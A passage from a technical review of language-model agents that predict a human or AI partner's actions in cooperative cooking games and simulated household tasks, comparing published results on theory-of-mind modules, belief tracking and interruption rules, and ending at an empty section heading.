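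The theory-of-mind module added between 8 and 9 points on each map, a little over half the value of the burger worth the fewest points. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but on both maps it is smaller than the combined standard error of the two scores. Each student played with both versions, so comparing each student's own scores could give a more precise estimate.

On the first map, students ranked the full agent highest for both cooperation and personal preference. On the second, they ranked the version without the module above the full agent on both, even though teams scored lower with it. That version did slightly more of the work on the second map (62% against 59%), and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may prefer a partner who does more.

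The group's earlier study, *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, looked more closely at how people experience such an agent. It had 68 valid participants and combined four communication conditions with two versions of the agent, one with a theory-of-mind module and one without. The module had no significant effect on the team's score, but people felt better understood by the agent that had it. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.336), which researchers usually consider small.

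The same module seemed more useful with a scripted partner, where the score was 136 with it and 115.5 without it. This may be because people also adapt. If the agent keeps making lettuce, a person can switch to beef without the agent having to predict anything, but when the partner follows a fixed routine, only the agent can adapt. Tests with scripted partners may therefore overstate how much a prediction step would help a team that includes a human.

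### An earlier design: the Hierarchical Language Agent

Before DPT-Agent, *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that divides fast and slow work in this game, using two language models and a script. GPT-3.5, the slow part, interprets messages from the human player, such as "one more". A small Llama 2 model chooses the next skill, and the script carries it out. Until GPT-3.5 has interpreted a message, the Llama 2 model works from the original wording, so the agent can start on a clear request at once and adjust later if the request was ambiguous.

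Liu and colleagues compared the complete agent with versions that lacked one of the two models. Sixty volunteers played, 15 on each of four maps:

| Agent | Time to choose a skill | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model only | 4.16 s | 80.9 | 33.0 | 102.4 | 60.8 |
| Fast model only | 2.30 s | 92.5 | 57.7 | 103.8 | 71.2 |
| Both | 1.07 s | 114.4 | 100.3 | 130.3 | 117.2 |

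The small model was faster with the slow model's help than without it, probably in part because its input was shorter. When it worked alone, its input also included the message history, the current orders and the state of the kitchen. A slow model can therefore reduce the delay before each action by shortening the fast model's input.

The slow model interprets the partner's requests instead of predicting the partner's actions from their behaviour, so these scores don't measure how much prediction helps. The closest test removed the interpretation step and used ten ambiguous requests. The success rate fell from 70% to 60%, and the average completion time rose from 28 to 41 seconds. When a single call combined interpretation with the slow model's other jobs, the success rate was 50% and the average time was 44 seconds.

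### A later design: DPMT

*DPMT*, a 2025 conference paper by Li, Ding and colleagues, presents a dual process multi-scale theory of mind framework in which an agent predicts what a silent partner will do from the partner's behaviour alone. A slow model reasons in three stages. It first judges what the partner knows about the recipes and orders, then identifies a working style, such as preparing all the ingredients first, and finally predicts the partner's next movement and skill. Each stage depends on the previous one's answer, so their delays add up. A small model chooses the agent's skills in a separate thread, using the slow model's predictions.

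In the first experiment, a person followed a fixed strategy for five games on each map. The Hierarchical Language Agent received no messages:

| Agent | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPMT with GPT-4o as the slow model | 121 | 101 | 104 |
| DPMT with Qwen-72B as the slow model | 100 | 95 | 105 |
| DPMT without theory of mind | 44 | 23 | 9 |
| Hierarchical Language Agent | 99 | 60 | 87 |

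Removing theory of mind had a far larger effect in DPMT than in DPT-Agent, but it removed more than a prediction. The three stages make up DPMT's entire slow system, so without them the small model gets no help from GPT-4o. DPT-Agent without its theory-of-mind module still has a finite-state machine and a large model writing rules. The Hierarchical Language Agent did well without a model of its silent partner's behaviour, so the lack of one can't fully explain a score of 9.

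Li and colleagues also removed one stage at a time, which is a better test because GPT-4o stays in the system. Scores fell on all three maps whichever stage they removed. Removing the prediction of intentions hurt scores especially on Quick, and removing the description of style hurt them especially on Bottleneck, where the cooks share a narrow passage. These results suggest that the predictions themselves helped, though five games per map is a small sample.

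In a second experiment, 30 people played however they liked and rated the agents on skill, smooth collaboration and understanding of their intentions. The full agent averaged just over 4 out of 5 on every map, compared with about 3 for the Hierarchical Language Agent and just over 2 for DPMT without theory of mind. The full agent also had the highest game scores, so people may have rated it highly because it played well, whether or not they felt it understood them.

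### Faster models in 2026

The delays in Pan and colleagues' October 2026 tests are still long by the standards of a live kitchen. GPT-6.1-sol's 19 seconds would be about 76 time steps in DPT-Agent's game. Models that their developers promote for speed did better, but not by much:

| Model | Response time | Average score with the game running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol, medium effort | 18.97 s | 1.51 |
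| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 s | 2.44 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 s | 5.95 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 s | 16.62 |
| Jev | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| Open-Jev-2B | 0.41 s | 1.65 |

The last three are decision models, which score the options on a list instead of writing an answer. Open-Jev-2B was the fastest model in the table but scored about the same as the slowest, so speed alone isn't enough. A decision model could make a two-stage choice quickly by scoring the partner's options first and then its own. At Jev's speed, these two calls would take about a second, or four steps in DPT-Agent's kitchen. None of these games has a partner, so it's unknown whether the model's predictions would be accurate enough to help.

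Pan and colleagues also moved all the slow reasoning out of the game. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol analyzed Jev's failures, tested corrections with the game paused and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow. With these instructions, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no calls to the slower model during play. For a game with a partner, such instructions could cover common habits and how to respond to them, but the agent would still have to work out during play which habits a new partner has.

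## BayesBeliefAgent: deciding when a changed prediction should interrupt a plan

Many language-model agents choose a new skill only when the current one ends, so they can keep following a plan after the prediction behind it has changed. Suppose a cook controlled by such an agent sets off to wash plates because its partner is boiling rice. When the cook is halfway to the sink, the partner abandons the rice and heads there too. The cook may update its prediction at once, but it keeps walking to the sink because its current skill hasn't ended.

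Goel and colleagues built BayesBeliefAgent for this problem. A small statistical program tracks what the partner is doing, and a language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) chooses the agent's skills. When the partner does something unexpected, the program can interrupt the current skill and call the model early.

### Measuring the belief-action gap

The belief-action gap is the share of decisions in which an agent with a correct estimate of its partner still takes an action that doesn't fit it:

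`gap = decisions with a correct estimate and an ill-fitting skill / decisions with a correct estimate`

A skill is ill-fitting if it duplicates the partner's work, fails to complement it, or suits something the partner has stopped doing. The gap measures the difference between literal and functional theory of mind.

Other researchers use the same name for different quantities. Sobotka and colleagues look at the payoff a model gives up by not playing the best response to its own estimate. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, also measure lost value, for a single agent finding its way through a grid with a key and a locked door:

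`gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action`

Both values are calculated under the agent's own belief. With gpt-oss-20b, this gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27 when the model reasoned before acting, even though the belief that the researchers decoded from its internal activity became less certain. Part of the fall may have occurred because good and bad actions differ less in value when the belief is uncertain.

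Goel and colleagues' version gives harmless and harmful mistakes equal weight. It also uses a fixed table of which jobs complement each other, regardless of the state of the kitchen. In that table, serving does not complement cooking rice, so an agent that delivers a finished burrito while its partner cooks rice adds to the gap, even though the goal of the game is to deliver food. A lower gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean a higher score.

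### How the tracker works

The tracker keeps a probability b(s) for each skill s that the partner might be carrying out. When the partner moves, it calculates L(s), the probability of that move for a player carrying out skill s, and applies Bayes' rule:

`b(s) ← b(s) × L(s) / (sum of b × L over all skills)`

To calculate L, the tracker assumes that the partner moves roughly as the agent's own path-finding program would. When the partner visibly finishes a skill, the tracker starts again from how often the partner has completed each one:

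`b(s) = (times completed + 1) / (all completions + number of skills)`

Here is an invented example with three skills. The partner has cooked rice six times, chopped meat once and never washed plates. Its first few moves fit all three skills equally well, so the probabilities don't change. Then it steps towards the sink:

| Skill | Times completed | b before | L for the step | b × L | b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
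| Cook rice | 6 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.021 | 0.17 |
| Chop meat | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.17 |
| Wash plates | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.66 |

One move is enough to make washing the most likely skill. Whether the agent drops what it is doing depends on a separate rule, which uses the estimate from before the move. The agent interrupts its skill only if all of these are true:

- the partner's behaviour has a likelihood below 0.04 under the estimated skill
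- that estimate has stayed the same for three updates
- its probability is at least 0.65
- the agent is in the middle of a skill
- a six-step cooldown since the last interruption has passed

In the example, cooking rice had a probability of 0.70 and the step had a likelihood of 0.03, so the agent stopped and called GPT-4o with the new probabilities. If the probability of cooking rice had started at 0.60, the agent would have kept going.

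The rule can miss a changed prediction because it never checks whether the estimate has changed since the agent chose its current skill. Suppose a rice cook would step towards the sink 10% of the time instead of 3%. When the partner takes that step, washing still becomes the leading estimate, at 0.47, but that move alone doesn't count as a contradiction. The tracker then compares the partner's later moves with washing, which they fit. The agent can therefore finish a skill it chose when cooking rice was the leading estimate.

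The published algorithm may catch some of these cases, since it multiplies the likelihoods of up to ten recent moves. But the product can also fall below the threshold when every move is ordinary. For example, ten moves with a likelihood of 0.7 each give a product of 0.028.

Two studies support leaving this arithmetic to a program. Sobotka and colleagues compared changes in models' internal estimates with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. In repeated two-choice games, the two agreed fairly well at first, but their correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and the models increasingly underreacted to new evidence. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found a similar weakness in poker, where Llama 3.1 70B's estimates of an opponent's hand were closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the opponent's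 actions implied.

### Equal accuracy, smaller gap

Goel and colleagues tested the agent on three layouts of Burrito-AI, an extension of Overcooked in which two players make burritos for 2,400 time steps. The partners were 12 programs trained by reinforcement learning with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs. These jobs were plating and washing in Group 1, chopping and cooking rice in Group 2, and fetching mushrooms and fetching rice in Group 3. Each group had one partner rewarded for both jobs, one penalized for both, and two rewarded for only one.

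The main comparison is with ProAgent, which doesn't interrupt a skill when its partner changes course:

| Layout | Agent | Partner's skill predicted correctly | Belief-action gap | Duplicated skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | BayesBeliefAgent | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| | ProAgent | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Ring | BayesBeliefAgent | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| | ProAgent | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Forced Coordination | BayesBeliefAgent | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
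| | ProAgent | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

In Open, BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent predicted their partners almost equally well, but BayesBeliefAgent had half the gap and half the duplicated work. Within three steps of an unexpected move by the partner, BayesBeliefAgent was carrying out a complementary skill 66% of the time, compared with 39% for ProAgent.

The rows labelled ProAgent may describe a different agent. The appendix caption for the detailed results describes the comparison agent as a version of BayesBeliefAgent that never interrupts its skills. The differences in gap also match those reported elsewhere for that version, to two decimal places in all seven settings. The ProAgent prompt in the appendix instructs the model to give only one action, so it's unclear what prediction the researchers would have scored.

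If the caption is right, the near-equal accuracy is unsurprising, because both agents use the same tracker. The result would be more informative, since the agents would differ only in whether they interrupt. If the label is right, BayesBeliefAgent had another advantage, because its prompt suggests jobs that complement the partner's, which is very close to what the gap measures.

### Prediction as context or as an interruption signal

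The tracker's estimate can reach the agent's behaviour by two routes. The code can put it in the language model's prompt, or it can use it to decide when to call the model. Goel and colleagues tested each route alone, both together and neither:

| Layout and partners | Neither | Prompt only | Interruption only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, Group 1 | 1080 | 1190 | 1405 | 1533 |
| Open, Group 2 | 274 | 263 | 305 | 337 |
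| Open, Group 3 | 1015 | 1110 | 1325 | 1420 |
| Ring, Group 1 | 212 | 566 | 610 | 663 |
| Ring, Group 2 | 215 | 264 | 225 | 231 |
| Ring, Group 3 | 607 | 439 | 475 | 506 |

With Group 1 in Open, putting the estimate in the prompt added 110 points, using it to interrupt plans added 325, and doing both added 453. In the interruption-only version, GPT-4o receives the usual current state of the kitchen without the estimate, but the interruption lets it choose again at a better moment. A prediction can therefore help an agent even if the model would have misread or ignored it in the prompt.

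Interruption alone beat the prompt alone in every row except Ring with Group 2. In Ring with Group 3, the version with neither did best, though its scores had a standard deviation of 582. In Forced Coordination, every version scored between 7 and 18. Adding interruption to the prompt reliably raised the score only in Open with Groups 1 and 3, where the 95% confidence intervals for the increase exclude zero (75 to 601 points for Group 1).

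The gains are surprisingly large for so few interruptions. With Group 1 in Open, the full agent interrupted itself twice per game. Skills time out after 30 steps, so two interruptions can save at most about 60 of the 2,400 steps, or 2.5% of the game. Yet the agent scored 29% higher than it did with the prompt alone. With a stricter threshold, it interrupted itself 0.8 times per game and still scored 1450.

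The same question applies to the gap. If no skill lasts longer than 30 steps, the model makes at least 80 decisions per game. Reducing the gap from 0.43 to 0.17, as reported for these partners, means changing about 17 of those decisions. Perhaps one well-timed interruption breaks a long deadlock or puts the two cooks into a better routine. Chance could also explain some of the difference. A record of what happened after each interruption would help distinguish these explanations.

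### What the interruptions cost

A simpler agent could just replan more often. Goel and colleagues tried three such triggers, giving the model the same information each time. These are the results in Open with Group 1:

| When the agent replans | Score | Replans per game |
|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts a confident estimate | 1533 | 2 |
| Every ten steps | 1490 | 43 |
| The partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 1510 | 169 |
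| A second language model decides | 1480 | 119 |

The scores are practically equal, so BayesBeliefAgent's advantage here is that it needs far fewer interruptions. However, at least one of the simple triggers outscored it in six of the nine combinations of layout and group, although three of those differences, all in Forced Coordination, were tiny. In Open with Group 2, replanning every ten steps scored 515, compared with 337 for BayesBeliefAgent.

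Comparing 2 with 169 also overstates the reduction in model calls. The count evidently covers only interruptions, and the agent still needs a call whenever a skill ends, which means at least 80 calls per game. The trigger that uses a second language model makes more calls than its count includes, because each decision about whether to replan also requires a call.

Reducing the number of calls matters most when the partner doesn't wait for the agent. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots that completed every navigation task, but 85.5% of the robots' replanning calls took longer than the 2.5-second limit. The success rate alone would not have shown these delays. Their controller, BRACE, also has a cooldown and makes the agent keep each new plan for a minimum number of steps. Shortening the prompts reduced the share of late calls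 to 4.7%. A developer could use a partner model to decide when to call and shorter prompts to make each call faster.

### Scores against other agents

The full comparison includes Hypothetical Minds, which writes and scores guesses about its partner's strategy, and several agents trained by reinforcement learning. All the language-model agents in this table use GPT-4o:

| Layout and partners | ProAgent | Hypothetical Minds | BayesBeliefAgent | Best trained agent |
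|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, Group 1 | 732 | 608 | 1533 | 1625 (BP) |
| Open, Group 2 | 388 | 369 | 337 | 484 (BP) |
| Open, Group 3 | 549 | 480 | 1420 | 1101 (TALENTS) |
| Ring, Group 1 | 313 | 388 | 663 | 1124 (GAMMA) |
| Ring, Group 2 | 161 | 188 | 231 | 935 (TALENTS) |
| Ring, Group 3 | 271 | 275 | 506 | 1237 (TALENTS) |
| Forced Coordination, Group 1 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 95 (BP) |
| Forced Coordination, Group 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 84 (BP) |
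| Forced Coordination, Group 3 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 76 (BP) |

BayesBeliefAgent had a higher average score than the other two language-model agents in every layout, which supports Goel and colleagues' claim that it outperforms them, but it scored below both in Open with Group 2. Its scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 232 on an average of 231 in Ring with Group 2. Some of that variation comes from the groups themselves, because each mixes partners that like a job with partners that avoid it.

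Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised BayesBeliefAgent's score in three of the six Open and Ring settings and lowered it in the other three. Hypothetical Minds did worse than ProAgent with all three groups in Open, so keeping several written guesses gave it no advantage there.

ProAgent may be weaker here than in its original form. Zhang and colleagues prompted the model to write an analysis before its plan, but under the 2026 prompt it must think silently and return only an action. With GPT-4o, that is single-stage prompting with no written reasoning.

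The version of BayesBeliefAgent with neither use of the tracker scored 1080 with Group 1 in Open, 348 points more than ProAgent. According to the appendix, this version shares the full agent's instructions, which require it to describe the partner's role and predict an action before planning. If so, over two-fifths of BayesBeliefAgent's lead over ProAgent in that setting came from the prompt, without tracking or interruption. This version also beat ProAgent in seven of the nine settings. However, the two agents' prompts differ in other ways, including advice to avoid duplicating work, so prediction alone may not explain the gain.

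### Why the trained agents did better

A trained agent had the highest score in eight of the nine settings. TALENTS, one of the strongest trained agents, also predicts its partner's actions, so this result isn't evidence against prediction. According to *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), TALENTS learns a set of partner types from recorded games and practises a response to each. During play, it uses each type to predict the partner's next action and responds to the type with the highest weight.

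After each update, TALENTS redistributes a small share of the weight equally among all the types, so a type that has been wrong for a long time can regain weight quickly if the partner changes. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without this sharing failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

TALENTS also learned its responses in training. This takes about 24 hours, plus four to six hours for the model of partner types, and has to be done for the specific game. GPT-4o has to work out what to do with its estimate, and Goel and colleagues regard the language model's planning as the main remaining bottleneck.

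Forced Coordination is also hard for trained agents. In its own study, TALENTS scored between 34 and 57 on this layout and more than 560 on every other. If the partner avoids a job that only the partner can reach, the agent can't do that job itself, however accurate its predictions are.

With partners that adapt, BayesBeliefAgent's lead was less consistent. Goel and colleagues also paired BayesBeliefAgent, ProAgent, TALENTS and GAMMA with one another and with copies of themselves. BayesBeliefAgent averaged 1067 points to ProAgent's 1044 in Open, and 1034 to ProAgent's 399 in Ring. With TALENTS as the partner in Open, ProAgent scored 1934 and BayesBeliefAgent 1917, perhaps because TALENTS did the adapting for both.

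Language models can also beat trained agents when they plan before the game. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had newer models write complete programs to play another version of Overcooked and improve them through practice games. They then paired programs from separate runs that had never played together. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged between 130 and 218 points across six layouts, while the best published trained agent in each layout averaged between 6 and 112. The paired programs came from the same model, which makes them easier partners than a cook who refuses to wash plates. But some programs included a model of how the partner would respond, which they could use at every step without calling a language model.

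## Household tasks in PARTNR: the same agent with and without prediction

ProAgent's ablation compared one agent with and without a stated prediction, but only in one kitchen and over an unknown number of games. In October 2026, Szlatincsán and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on 1,000 household tasks with four language models. A simulated human and a robot worked on each task together, each with its own copy of the model. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the pair completed fewer tasks when each agent had to predict the other's next action before choosing its own.

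### The tasks and the three switches

The tasks come from PARTNR (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 100,000 instructions in everyday language, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink, set in 60 simulated houses. Each task has an average of 4.7 requirements, and the pair succeeds only by meeting all of them. Some tasks also fix the order of the steps.

Prediction looked promising in PARTNR because the agents coordinated badly without it. In Chang and colleagues' tests, two agents with separate models took 3,295 simulator steps per task, while one agent working alone took 2,519. When a single model controlled both agents, they took 2,298. Two people working together took 2,370 steps, compared with 3,047 for one person. Chang and colleagues concluded that knowing or inferring the partner's intentions could save time. However, the single model chose both agents' actions,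 so it didn't have to rely on predictions, which can be wrong.

Szlatincsán and colleagues used four models: Llama 3.1 8B, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. Both agents know the rooms and furniture from the start but have to find the objects. The robot can take nine types of action, including moving, picking up and placing. The human can take those and five more, such as cleaning an object or switching it on. The agents can't send each other messages, whereas *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) extends PARTNR with dialogue.

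The researchers switched three things on and off independently:

- **Partner visibility.** While the two are in the same room, each agent receives short descriptions of what the other is doing, such as walking in the hallway or picking up an apple. It also learns about the objects its partner can see at that moment.
- **Shared object knowledge.** When the agents are in the same room, they pool what they know about where objects are. Nothing in the pooled list shows which agent found or moved an object.
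- **Required prediction.** The model must state the partner's next action before its own.

With four models, this gives 32 runs of 1,000 tasks, or 16 pairs of runs that differ only in whether the prompt requires a prediction.

As in ProAgent, the model writes its prediction in the same call as its reasoning and action, between the two. In one printed example, the agents have to put a candle, a candle holder and a plant on a table in the living room. The model has found the objects in the hallway and has seen its partner walking in the living room. It predicts that the partner will explore a bedroom next, and sends its agent to the hallway table. The reasoning, prediction and action all go into the history for the next decision. Unlike ProAgent, this procedure has no step for replacing or marking a wrong prediction in memory.

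### Lower success, and usually longer episodes

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first without the prediction step and then with it:

| Model | No shared information | Shared objects | Partner visible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 60.9 → 55.0 | 54.3 → 56.2 | 58.8 → 56.6 | 62.3 → 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 76.0 → 72.9 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 77.5 → 72.8 |
| Gemini | 80.4 → 76.0 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 81.1 → 78.6 |
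| DeepSeek | 82.3 → 75.2 | 82.2 → 75.6 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

The 15 drops range from 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points, and the average change over all 16 pairs is a drop of 3.9 points. DeepSeek, the best model without prediction, has the largest drop.

The average number of simulator steps per task changed less consistently:

| Model | No shared information | Shared objects | Partner visible | Both |
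|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4,214 → 4,243 | 4,914 → 4,121 | 4,022 → 4,017 | 3,781 → 3,890 |
| Llama 70B | 3,056 → 3,648 | 3,041 → 3,125 | 3,425 → 3,019 | 3,095 → 2,849 |
| Gemini | 4,118 → 4,304 | 3,081 → 3,416 | 3,193 → 3,453 | 2,911 → 3,107 |
| DeepSeek | 3,857 → 5,486 | 2,951 → 4,249 | 3,112 → 3,927 | 2,794 → 3,551 |

When no information was shared, DeepSeek's episodes were 42% longer with prediction than without it, and its two agents together made about nine more model calls per task, an increase of a third. But its robot carried out individual actions more reliably with prediction in all four conditions.

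When the partner was visible, prediction shortened Llama 70B's episodes by 406 steps without shared object knowledge and 246 steps with it. This may not reflect greater efficiency, because an episode ends once both agents have declared themselves finished, so giving up early also shortens it. The share of tasks Llama 70B completed in these conditions was about 4 or 5 percentage points lower with prediction.

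Success rose with prediction only for Llama 8B with shared object knowledge alone. The rise of 1.9 points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 2.2 points, so it may be chance. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the weak model was confused by objects that appeared or moved in its list for no stated reason, and that predicting the partner's action helped it work out who was responsible. Steps and redundant work also fell, which fits that explanation. But this was also Llama 8B's worst condition without prediction. With prediction, it completed between 55% and 57% of tasks whatever information it had, so the rise reflects a low starting point more than an unusually good result.

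### Seeing the partner helped more than predicting it

Partner visibility reduced redundant work for every model. This table covers the runs without prediction and gives the share of actions that were unnecessary for the task:

| Model | No shared information | Shared objects | Partner visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 62.3% | 69.6% | 58.5% |
| Llama 70B | 39.4% | 43.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini | 44.3% | 38.2% | 33.0% |
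| DeepSeek | 38.2% | 34.8% | 28.1% |

Gemini and DeepSeek also had their highest success rates with the partner visible and no prediction step. Their success improved by only about one point, but their episodes became roughly a fifth shorter. Sharing object knowledge shortened episodes by about a quarter, because the agents spent less time searching. For both Llama models, however, sharing object knowledge without making the partner visible led to more redundant work. An agent that learns where a cup is, but not that its partner is already fetching it, may well go for the same cup.

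Part of the benefit of visibility could come from information about the objects the partner sees, which arrives in the same update. To help separate the two effects, Szlatincsán and colleagues ran the Llama agents again with complete and current knowledge of every object in the house, so the partner's view could add nothing. Watching the partner still cut unnecessary actions, from 60.0% to 54.8% for Llama 8B and from 35.6% to 31.5% for Llama 70B, but it no longer helped the agents complete more tasks.

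In the same runs, little of the redundant work came from not knowing where things were. Two agents that both know where everything is can still choose the same plate. Complete knowledge shortened the episodes by 43% when the partner wasn't visible, but even Llama 70B still wasted about a third of its actions.

### Recognition and anticipation

The two agents finish their actions at different times, so when one makes a prediction, the other is usually in the middle of an action. Suppose the human is carrying a cup to a table and will then put it down. The robot could predict the human's current action, "navigate to the table", or the next one, "place the cup on the table".

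Szlatincsán and colleagues score every prediction in two ways:

- **Lenient:** correct if it matches the partner's current action or its next one.
- **Strict:** correct only if it matches the next one.

Both of the robot's predictions pass the lenient test, but only the second passes the strict one. The first prediction shows recognition, which an agent can achieve by copying a description of its partner from the prompt, whereas the second shows anticipation, the ability a prediction step is supposed to use.

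Strict scoring lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, or over a third. Counting only the type of action, and ignoring which object or room it involved, the best strict accuracy in the main runs was 35.4%, by Llama 70B's robot with both kinds of shared information. Complete knowledge of the house raised Llama 70B's best to 45.9%. These are its scores with complete knowledge:

| | Robot, lenient | Human, lenient | Robot, strict | Human, strict |
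|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner not visible | 57.0% | 64.2% | 43.8% | 45.9% |
| Partner visible | 65.6% | 70.8% | 43.5% | 43.1% |

Under lenient scoring, seeing the partner appears to make the agents better at predicting. Under strict scoring, it makes no difference to the robot's predictions and makes the human's slightly worse. The agents used the extra information to recognise the partner's current action, but it didn't help them predict the next one.

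The action type is also a coarse prediction. An agent trying to avoid duplicating work benefits more from knowing which cup its partner will pick up than from knowing whether the next action is a pick or a place. Strict accuracy, which required every detail to match except which of several similar objects the agent meant, reached at most 23.2% in the main runs and 31.3% with complete knowledge.

The researchers don't report a simple baseline, so it's hard to judge how good these figures are. A random guess among nine types of action would be right 11% of the time, but always guessing "navigate" might do considerably better, because agents in a large house spend many of their actions moving around. Regardless of the baseline, a forecast that is right 35% of the time is worth following only where the safe choice gains little.

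Strict scoring is arguably too demanding a measure of usefulness. A robot that recognises that the human is already carrying the plates can move on to the glasses, even if it can't predict the human's next step. But when the partner is visible, the prompt already contains that information, so restating it as a prediction adds little.

Mangalindan and colleagues' construction robot instead predicts the person's target picture, which stays fixed throughout the task, so every move the person makes gives more evidence about it. The robot and the person also take turns, so the robot can't mistake an unfinished action for the person's next one. The target picture may be easier and more useful to predict than a partner's next step, although the evidence comes from only five participants.

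### Did the agents leave work for each other?

Szlatincsán and colleagues attribute the drop to premature commitment, in which an agent acts on what it expects its partner to do without waiting to see whether the partner does it. In the candle task, the robot might predict that the human will fetch the plant, so it carries only the candle and its holder and declares itself finished. If the human expects the robot to fetch the plant, the plant stays in the hallway.

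Redundant work fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons even as success dropped. This suggests that the agents were leaving more to each other, since redundant work should have risen if they were getting in each other's way. It fell in all eight comparisons with Gemini and DeepSeek but rose slightly in three of the four with Llama 70B, so the explanation fits that model less well.

DeepSeek also lost less when its predictions were better. This table compares the robot's lenient accuracy on action type with the drop in success:

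| Information | DeepSeek, accuracy | DeepSeek, drop in points | Llama 70B, accuracy | Llama 70B, drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shared | 27.9% | 7.1 | 38.5% | 3.1 |
| Shared objects | 37.1% | 6.6 | 43.6% | 4.8 |
| Partner visible | 43.8% | 5.2 | 52.9% | 3.7 |
| Both | 49.0% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 4.7 |

If agents act on their predictions, more accurate predictions should do less damage. The DeepSeek results fit that pattern exactly, but the Llama 70B results don't fit it at all. Even for DeepSeek, the extra information could have reduced the damage in another way, such as by letting an agent notice that a job still needed doing.

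With no shared information, DeepSeek's robot made 39.0% of its predictions after the human had finished for good, when the only correct prediction was that the human was done. Only 18.7% of all its predictions were right under strict scoring. If both averages cover the same decisions, at least half of its predictions about a finished partner must have been wrong. In those cases it expected help from someone who had stopped working, a mistake that could leave a task incomplete. The published figures don't show what the robot did after these predictions.

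The failed tasks fit less well with the simplest version of the explanation, that each agent left one last job to the other. The additional failures should then have been near misses. An average task with one requirement missing would be about 79% complete. For DeepSeek with no shared information, enough near misses to account for the drop would have raised the average completion of failed tasks from 49% to about 58%, but it was 48%. Agents could still have left several jobs to each other, or missed an early step that later ones depended on.

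Agents in PARTNR stop too soon even when they aren't asked for a prediction. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) lists early stopping among the common failures of the models tested, along with leaving one agent idle while the other works. The prediction prompt may have made early stopping more common for some reason unrelated to the partner. With the Llama models, the prompt reduced the number of decisions per task in six of eight comparisons, and Szlatincsán and colleagues interpret this partly as earlier stopping.

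To help settle the question, researchers could check the logs for each requirement left undone and see whether either agent had predicted that the other would handle it. They could also replace the model's predictions with correct or deliberately wrong ones and measure how success changes. Sivakumaran and colleagues tried supplying correct predictions in Overcooked, where agents that were told their partner's real next action and intention scored highest.

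Success also fell with prediction in all four comparisons where the agents had complete knowledge of the house, so it seems unlikely that prediction hurt only because the agents couldn't see enough to predict well. In these comparisons, Llama 8B lost 6.2 points without partner visibility and 2.3 with it. Llama 70B lost 1.6 and 0.6 points, which is within the range of chance, so prediction was close to harmless for the larger model when it had complete knowledge of the house.

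### Spontaneous and required reasoning about the partner

Without a prediction step, the better models mentioned their partner more often. These are the robot's figures with no shared information:

| Model | Mentions partner, no prediction | Tasks completed, no prediction | Mentions partner, with prediction | Tasks completed, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 60.9% | 85.5% | 55.0% |
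| Llama 70B | 13.3% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.9% |
| Gemini | 30.4% | 80.4% | 91.7% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek | 39.1% | 82.3% | 99.9% | 75.2% |

The last two columns show that requiring a model to think about its partner doesn't lead to success. The matching order in the first two columns is weak evidence that thinking about the partner and success are connected, because it comes from only four models. Any connection might also arise because a stronger model is likely to be better at many things, including noticing when its partner matters.

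When a model mentioned its partner more often, it didn't reliably get better results. Making the partner visible roughly doubled Llama 8B's rate of mentions, to 20.5%, but the model's success fell by about two points. When DeepSeek had to make a prediction, it mentioned its partner in nearly every decision, yet with no shared information its robot predicted the partner's action type less accurately than any other model's.

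Spontaneous reasoning may have the advantage that the model can think about its partner only when the partner affects its decision. An agent exploring an empty bedroom doesn't need to guess what is happening in the kitchen. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) describes something similar in small neural networks without language, which came to model their partners without any dedicated mechanism. A language model that is required to predict must guess at every step, including those where it has no basis for a guess and no use for one.

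### What else could have caused the drop

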